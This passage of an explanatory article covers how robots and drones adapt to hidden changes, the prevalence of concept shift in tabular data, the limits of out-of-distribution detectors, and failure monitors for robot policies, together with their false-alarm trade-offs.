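The standard controller also adapts a little, because it adds up past errors and corrects for them. It can cancel the average wind within a lap but reacts too slowly to gusts.

In a wind of 12.1 metres per second, Neural-Fly reduced the error by 12.9 centimetres compared with the standard controller. Adapting without the learned patterns reduced it by 10.4 centimetres, so most of the benefit came from adaptation itself. The learned patterns mattered more in the varying wind, where adding them cut the error from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres.

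Patterns learned on a different, lighter drone worked almost as well, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind. Such differences in error matter in tight spaces. In another test, the drone flew through a gate with about 10 centimetres of clearance, which is roughly the standard controller's average error in a light wind.

### Adaptation starts with an error

Both systems are several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best robots of late 2026 can do, but their main limitations come from the method.

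This kind of robot has to move wrongly before it can infer that something has changed. The first error is usually small, but sometimes it is too large to recover from. An object in free fall drops 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the interval between RMA's updates, and 1.2 metres in half a second, the length of its record. Kumar and colleagues report that the robot sometimes fell after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. They recommend adding a camera, since without one a robot on dry concrete cannot detect a step or an oil patch a metre ahead.

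Movement also has to provide information about the condition. For example, a robot standing still on a level floor gets almost no information about how slippery the floor is.

Correcting more of the error at each update shortens the delay but increases the effect of noise. In the single-coefficient example, removing 80% of the error at each update would bring the estimate to 3.84 newtons after two updates. But a false measurement of 1 newton would then shift the estimate by 0.8 newtons instead of 0.2.

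O'Connell and colleagues proved a limit on the drone's eventual position error. The limit grows with the measurement noise, with any part of the air's force that the learned patterns can't represent, and with the speed at which the wind changes. It also grows with the size of the coefficients, because the rule keeps pulling them towards zero. In their tests, Neural-Fly's error was larger in changing wind, as the limit suggests. It averaged 5.3 centimetres in a steady wind of 8.5 metres per second and 6.9 centimetres when the wind varied around that speed.

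Adaptation also depends on which variations the training included. Both systems worked beyond their training ranges, the robot with twice the load and the drone in twice the wind, but training had already varied load and wind. RMA trained with motors at 90% to 110% of normal strength, so its results are weak evidence of how the robot would handle a motor that has failed completely.

### How common are hidden changes?

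Experiments like these can't show how often hidden changes occur in ordinary use, because the researchers choose the conditions. Tables of data about people and traffic are better for measuring this because they cover many places and years.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data tables from one place or period and tested them on tables from another. When accuracy fell, they estimated how much of the fall came from different inputs and how much from concept shift, a change in the right answer for the same inputs. To do this, they gave more weight to inputs that were common in both datasets. If a model does worse on the new data even for these inputs, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

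| What the model predicts | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| An outcome of taxi trips | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| An outcome of traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
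| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | mostly people up to 25 | mostly people over 25 | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last case to have a strong covariate shift because most of the natural differences they found were concept shifts. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or periods. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs, according to the paper's introduction, and caused more than half of the fall in 87%, according to its detailed results.

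They suspect that the tables leave out variables that matter. For example, Namkoong, one of the researchers, explains in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that the California model had no information about language, which affects income differently in Puerto Rico. Adding language to the inputs improved the model's predictions for Puerto Rico. This is the same remedy as recording the hidden switch in the fitted-line example.

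These percentages don't apply to every kind of model. Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shift to be less common in image and language tasks, because a picture or a text usually contains most of what determines the right answer. By that reasoning, the input to a robot that measures only its own joints is more like the census table than like a picture. The 169 pairs also include only large falls in accuracy, so they show what usually caused those falls but not how often the relation changed.

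A larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), covers eight data sets and 172 pairs. It again found that concept shift was the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. This strengthens the result, but it is not an independent replication because much of the team was the same.

Other researchers blame *label shift*, a change in how often each answer is the correct one. According to *AdapTable* (2024), the study *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that falls in accuracy were strongly correlated with label shift. *AdapTable* also treats label shift as a main cause, and its method estimates the new frequencies and corrects the predictions. This raised the score on one data set from 47.6 to 63.7, but on another only from 79.3 to 79.6.

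The two findings are less opposed than they seem, because concept shift can cause label shift. Suppose people in two regions have identical recorded ages, jobs and education, but 40% of them earn more than $50,000 in one region and 15% in the other. The frequency of the answers differs, which is label shift, because the same recorded inputs lead to different answers, which is concept shift. A correlation with label shift therefore doesn't rule out concept shift as the cause.

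*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains how several kinds of shift can occur together. If an unrecorded factor that influences both the inputs and the answers becomes more or less common, the frequency of inputs, the frequency of answers and the relation between them can all change at once. The paper reports evidence of such hidden factors in widely used tabular data.

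They also found that extra inputs can help even if they don't cause the answer, as long as they carry information about the hidden factor. RMA's record of recent movements helps in a similar way, because a slipping foot is good evidence of an oily floor even though it doesn't make the floor oily.

Concept shift also seems harder to handle than covariate shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared two models on nine data sets, and both were less accurate under concept shift. The comparison is rough, since the data sets for the two kinds of shift could also differ in difficulty.

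### When more data makes a model worse

Collecting more data, a common response to poor performance, can increase a model's error if the data come from old conditions and the relation between inputs and answers has since changed. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out exactly when this happens for *ridge regression*, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on large coefficients. With no data, all the coefficients are zero, and more data moves them towards the values that hold in training.

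In a noise-free example, a single input has a variance of 1 and a training coefficient of 1. If the coefficient in use is 0.8, a model with no training data, which always answers zero, has an average squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, and a model with unlimited training data has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the coefficient in use is 0.3, the errors are 0.09 and 0.49, so the model with unlimited data does worse than the model with none.

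With many inputs, the coefficients can change in direction as well as size. Let κ be the length of the new list of coefficients relative to the old one, and θ the angle between the two lists. If all inputs vary equally, training data helps when

κ cos θ > 1/2

and hurts when κ cos θ is below 1/2. In the single-input example, this puts the dividing line at a coefficient of 0.5. If all the coefficients keep their direction and size except that their signs flip, κ cos θ is −1, and every additional batch of old data makes the expected error larger.

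If some inputs vary more than others, the error can fall and then rise as the data grows, or rise and then fall, because the model learns the effects of the more variable inputs first, from fewer examples. Those inputs need only small coefficients to have a given effect, so the penalty reduces their effect less.

Suppose one input varies strongly and another weakly, and each contributes 1 to the average squared size of the answer in training. In use, one of them stops having any effect. The errors below are for an idealised case where the model learns the effect of the strongly varying input completely before it starts learning the effect of the other.

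| What the model has learned | Error if the weakly varying input stops mattering | Error if the strongly varying input stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| the strongly varying input only | 0 | 2 |
| both inputs | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, a moderate amount of data is best, because the model has learned the relation that still holds but not yet the one that has failed. In the last column, a moderate amount is worst. Real learning is more gradual, so the actual curves have these shapes but are less extreme. The researchers set the penalty to its best value for the training conditions, so poor tuning does not explain the results.

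They found a similar effect when classifying images of handwritten digits and clothes. They split the images into components and, in the test images, shuffled the components that varied least, so that these no longer matched the labels. When few components remained reliable, models trained on more images were less accurate. The exact formulas apply only to ridge regression with very many inputs and examples, so an engineer can't use them to work out how much data is too much for a robot.

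The researchers also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. This resembles how a drone adapts in flight, because the network's weights stay fixed while it estimates hidden coefficients from recent evidence. When the rule behind the final question differed enough from the rule in the examples, longer prompts made the answers worse.

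A robot faces the same problem whenever its conditions change, because its record still contains measurements from before the change. RMA limits their influence by using only the last half second of the record. Neural-Fly has no fixed cut-off, but gradually gives old measurements less weight as new ones arrive. A longer memory would average out more noise in a steady wind, but after a gust the drone would keep correcting for the old wind for longer.

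## Whether a monitor can detect either kind of input

The walking robot and the drone correct for hidden changes without anyone having to notice them. Engineers can also leave a model as it is and add a monitor that raises an alarm when the model is likely to be wrong, so that a person or another system can step in. The range check on the fitted line was one such monitor. It caught the input at x = 3 but missed the hidden switch, and far more elaborate monitors also have trouble detecting hidden changes.

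### Confidence, distance and density

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input's score crosses a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

The simplest ones use the model's own confidence. A classifier computes an output zₖ for each class k and converts the outputs into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

The detector treats an input as suspicious when the highest class probability is low. With three classes, outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 94%, while outputs of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 51%.

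Other detectors use the model's *features*, the list of numbers h(x) in the layer just before the outputs. Engineers record the average features μₖ of each class in the training data. They also record a matrix Σ, the covariance, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = smallest value over k of (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

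With only one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the class average, squared. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 scores 3² = 9.

Engineers can also train a separate model to estimate the density p(x), which is high where training inputs are concentrated and low where they are sparse. The monitor flags an input when its p(x) is low.

### How researchers score a detector

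The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose four familiar inputs get suspicion scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unfamiliar ones get 4, 5 and 7. Pairing each familiar input with each unfamiliar one gives 12 pairs. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

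AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working monitor has to use one. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure what share of unfamiliar inputs also pass. A score with a high AUROC can still do poorly on this measure. In one comparison in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the highest-probability score had an average AUROC of 0.92 but let through 41% of the unfamiliar images.

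### Why networks can be certain far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence fails badly as a measure of familiarity in ReLU networks, a very common type. The units of a ReLU network pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input.

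A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each output changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising output and the next one keeps growing. If two outputs are 0.5t and 0.3t at distance t, the gap is 0.2t, and the higher probability is 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two outputs have identical slopes in any region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the network becomes certain.

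Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But it shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes them less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that another design, the radial basis function network, has low confidence far from its training data.

They also proposed a remedy: include noise images in training and teach the network to assign equal probability to every class for them. Other researchers did the same with real pictures of subjects outside those classes, a method called *outlier exposure*. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that it improved detection on most of their tests. But teaching the network to be unsure about unusual images also made it worse at handling harmless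 changes to familiar subjects, such as added noise, where its accuracy was more than 10% lower than after ordinary training.

### Why a high density does not mean a familiar input

Density models can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they learn what the training data look like instead of how to tell classes apart. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to its training images.

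The researchers measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density for house numbers about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Images of a single flat colour scored even lower, at 0.59. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and two other types of density model had the same fault.

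This happens because house-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. The middle can have the highest density and still contain almost no data. For example, if an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly all samples lie about √3072, or 55, units from that point.

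Researchers responded with detectors that check whether an input's density is typical of the training data or compare the densities from two models. Li and colleagues argue that better density estimates won't solve the problem, because telling two sources apart depends on the ratio of their densities, and a model of the training data gives only one of them. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs assigns low density to inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the data badly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because its density falls steadily as the input increases.

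The same thing happened with real features. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features less accurate, it became better at detecting unfamiliar images. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, also failed as a detector.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes, so its features may not distinguish those classes from anything else. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the predicted label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input came from the training distribution.

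One experiment used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Confidence scores were often low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many familiar photographs contain several objects, so the model is rightly unsure which label to give, and confidence barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of about 0.6). Across 14 image classifiers, when confidence-based scores let through 95% of the familiar images, they also let through over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

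Several popular improvements did not remove the problem:

- Methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own weights, which include comparing several trained copies, become less useful as the training set grows, because more data makes the weights more certain. Unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- An extra "anything else" class works only for inputs that resemble the examples of it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
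- Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, a classifier trained on both kinds of image could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar ones. The error was still over 5%.

Li and colleagues call that last error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, because their test used a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might have separated more of the images. Their general argument is convincing for unfamiliar inputs that share the features of a known class. It is a weaker objection to detecting very different inputs, where a detector that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful, as an AUROC of 0.92 shows.

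One reply, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026), reports that a widely used test set was faulty because its "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some poor results reflect faulty tests rather than poor detectors. But the paper mostly supports Li and colleagues, because on other data it found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier that had seen the unfamiliar images.

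Another approach is to choose the detector to suit the model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores across four image collections, two main types of network and several training methods. In convolutional networks, scores based on the raw outputs worked best on unfamiliar images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. In vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the usual patterns in the training data reproduced an image's features.

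A measure of how tightly each class's training examples clustered in the features could predict a good shortlist of detectors without any unfamiliar images. For a new convolutional network, the best detector on this shortlist fell short of the ideal choice by 55–80% less, on average, than the best fixed detector did. On a set of 47 larger models, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

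Other comparisons also found that a detector's performance depends on the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 models and attributed over 20% of the variation in performance to particular pairings of model and detector. Training methods that raised a model's ordinary accuracy sometimes made detection worse. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four training objectives and got the most consistent detection from cross-entropy, the standard one. An engineer therefore can't assume that a detector chosen from a published ranking will work on another model.

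For safety, whether the model's answer is wrong often matters more than whether the input is unfamiliar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that probability-based scores were best at detecting ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Low confidence is therefore a reasonable warning that the model may have confused two classes it was trained on, though confidence is a poor test of whether an input is familiar.

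### Why no score can detect a purely hidden contradiction

Better detectors can't solve every case. Suppose the right answers change while the inputs keep the same distribution, as when all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped. Let X be an input from before the change, X′ an independent input from after it, and s any score that a detector computes from a single input.

X and X′ have the same distribution, so s(X) and s(X′) do too. Exchanging them makes no difference, which means that each is equally likely to be the larger:

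P(s(X′) > s(X)) = P(s(X) > s(X′)) = a

Let t be the probability of a tie. The three possibilities add up to 1, so 2a + t = 1. AUROC counts ties as half, which gives

AUROC = a + t/2 = 1/2

At any threshold, the monitor also raises alarms at the same rate before and after the change. The proof assumes nothing about s, so it covers confidence, distance, density and any other score. Scoring a thousand inputs together doesn't help if they are independent, because the batch also has the same distribution before and after.

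In practice, when the right answers change, the inputs often change slightly too. A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most half the distance between the old and new input distributions, as Ben-David and colleagues define that distance. If the distance is 0.2, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs can detect at most 15% of the changed ones.

### Information that removes the limit

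A monitor can overcome this limit only with information from outside the single input, most directly from later outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases before a change and 50% after it. At the old error rate, the chance of five or more mistakes in ten cases is less than one in a million, so ten outcomes can be enough to reveal the change. But outcomes may arrive late, and for a self-driving car the first outcome may be a crash, so this kind of monitor protects later users more than the first one.

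A second sensor helps if it responds to the hidden condition. A force sensor under a robot's load would reveal extra weight, whereas a second camera pointed at the floor probably wouldn't.

The sequence of readings can also be enough for detection, as it was for the walking robot on the oily sheet. The proof does not apply there because the hidden change alters how each reading depends on the ones before it.

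A person can also supply the information, but only from a source the model lacks. A road worker knows that a lane is closed, but a remote operator who sees only the car's current camera image is as limited as the software if the image shows no sign of the closure.

### Visible contradictions that the features leave out

The proof does not apply when the evidence is in the input, but a monitor can still miss that evidence. If two images produce the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. Li and colleagues' training did not reward their network for learning what distinguishes dogs from cats, so no monitor that used the network's features could make up for that.

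More often the features contain the evidence, but variation in the other features obscures it. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an extra leg shifts one of them by 5. A monitor that looked only at that feature would detect the leg almost every time. The squared Mahalanobis distance instead sums the squared deviations of all 500 features. For ordinary images, this sum averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32, and the leg adds only 25 on average, so a monitor using this distance has an AUROC of about 0.71.

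Li and colleagues measured this effect on real networks. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set worsened detection of others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what the monitor must detect.

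The five-legged animals are a similar case. Vo and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of pictures labelled for what it had to detect, and a general-purpose detector has no such labels.

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to find prostate tumours either in infrared images, which record the chemistry of the tissue at each point, or in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared networks largely ignored shape and texture. When the researchers replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, removing all spatial detail, and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same treatment lowered accuracy on stained images by more than 20 points.

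Oh and colleagues then tested 11 ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and all of them worked less well on the infrared networks than on the others. They suggest this is probably because difficult cases often differ in tissue structure, which hardly affects the features of a network that ignores structure. The networks were therefore overconfident in the difficult cases, where a warning would have been most useful.

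A monitor for one known contradiction, such as Yang and colleagues' check on whether an instruction fits the scene, can work much better. But someone has to know in advance what can go wrong, as with Pomerleau's painted patches.

### Monitors that follow a robot's movements

A monitor has more evidence when it watches a robot, because it can follow each action as it unfolds. It also doesn't have to decide whether the scene is familiar. *SAFE* (2025) points out that robots with general-purpose policies often face new tasks and sometimes succeed at them, so an alarm for every new scene would stop many runs that were going well.

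The SAFE monitor reads the features in the last layer of a vision-language-action model. At each step, a small network trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures uses these features to output a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up these numbers as the run goes on. The idea is that failing runs have similar features even when the tasks differ. Reading the features takes less than a millisecond.

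The table shows the average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones in simulation. The researchers left some tasks out of the monitor's training and used them as the new tasks.

| What the monitor uses | Tasks in its training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely output symbol | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance to the features of earlier runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
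| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only the two models that output symbols. Its low scores suggest that a robot's policy, like an image classifier, can be confident while failing. SAFE's lead over the distance score is modest, and an AUROC of 0.78 means that in 22% of pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run looks worse. The alarms make sense to a person because they tend to come after the gripper misses an object, drops it or freezes. On a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. That is 390 failed runs, which is a lot to produce on purpose if the robot can damage things.

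SAFE sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses past successes to limit false alarms. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 90th-lowest. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time.

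That guarantee requires new runs to resemble the earlier ones. SAFE set the threshold on tasks from the monitor's training and applied it to new tasks, where the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Conformal prediction also doesn't limit missed failures.

Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, built a monitor that predicts whether a failure is close. It receives the last eight samples from two cameras, the robot's position readings and the commands it carried out, but doesn't read the policy's features. In tests, it caught 94.9% of the risky moments, and 61.1% of its alarms were right. With only the latest sample, it caught 75.5%, and 48.9% of its alarms were right. This supports the idea that the sequence contains evidence that a single moment lacks. The figures probably overstate the monitor's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers left out borderline moments and tested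 on only about 24 runs, all simulated.

### False alarms when failures are rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common failures are. Let r be the share of moments that are risky, D the share of those that the monitor detects, and F the share of safe moments that set off a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are right = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Song and colleagues' results imply that about 10.6% of their test moments were risky and that F was about 7.1%. The following figures assume the same D and F but rarer failures.

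| Risky moments | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10.6%, as in the test | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

In the last row, there are about 75 false alarms for every correct one. Stopping the robot at such an alarm makes sense only if ignoring a real danger is at least 75 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. The ratio gets worse as the robot improves, because fewer of its moments are risky.

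A monitor that checks ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 7.1% would raise more than 2,500 false alarms in an hour of safe operation. Song and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold during actual runs and required four risky readings in a row. 79% of the alarms were then correct. The improvement is smaller than it would be if the readings were independent, because consecutive readings share most of their samples and tend to be wrong together.

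Waiting for confirmation also takes time. Uber added a one-second pause before emergency braking because of false alarms, and at Tempe the pause delayed the response to a real danger.

### Choosing a threshold when accuracy falls gradually

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs degraded in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, which makes it harder to set a threshold than if the models had worked perfectly up to some limit and then failed. The shape of the decline depended on both the degradation and the network. Many small covered patches, which resemble falling snow, did more harm than one large patch of the same total area.

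These networks are old, and newer ones may tolerate more degradation. But when accuracy declines gradually, there is no obvious point at which a monitor should start rejecting images. If it rejects slightly blurred images, it loses many that the model would have classified correctly, but if it waits for heavier blur, it lets many errors through. Engineers can choose the lowest accuracy they will accept and find where the model drops below it, but they need labelled test images for each kind of degradation.

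Inputs that contradict a model's training don't follow this pattern. Adding a fifth leg to a photograph of a dog hardly changes the image, but it changes the right answer when the model is asked to count the legs. A threshold based on how much an image differs from the training data would therefore accept the five-legged dog and reject a blurred picture of an ordinary dog that the model could still recognise.

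### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if there is something safer to do. SAFE suggests that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. If a robot arm at a table stops, the only harm is usually a delay. But a drone can't safely switch off its motors in flight, and a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger.

When the monitor built by Song and colleagues raises an alarm, the software discards the remaining planned commands, adds a short recovery instruction suited to the stage of the task to the original instruction, and lets the same policy continue. In simulated runs with noisy movements and shifted objects and goals, this raised the success rate from about 71% to 80%. The added instruction may not explain the whole gain, because the policy also receives new images more often during a recovery. On a real robot, the rate rose from 82.5% to 88.3%, or seven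 more successes in 120 runs, which could easily be chance.

A retry can help an arm that missed its grip, but probably not a policy that never learned the movement it needs.

Lohn describes two options for vehicles. Driver-assistance software can hand control to a person, which works if that person is paying attention. A car can also rely less on the doubtful component, for example by giving more weight to lidar or radar when the camera images look unreliable. This works if the sensors fail for different reasons, but it leaves the car with fewer sensors to rely on.

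The software in a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a passenger. It has to choose between swerving and staying on course even when a detector flags the scene as unfamiliar, so a detector can't replace a model that handles unfamiliar inputs reasonably well.
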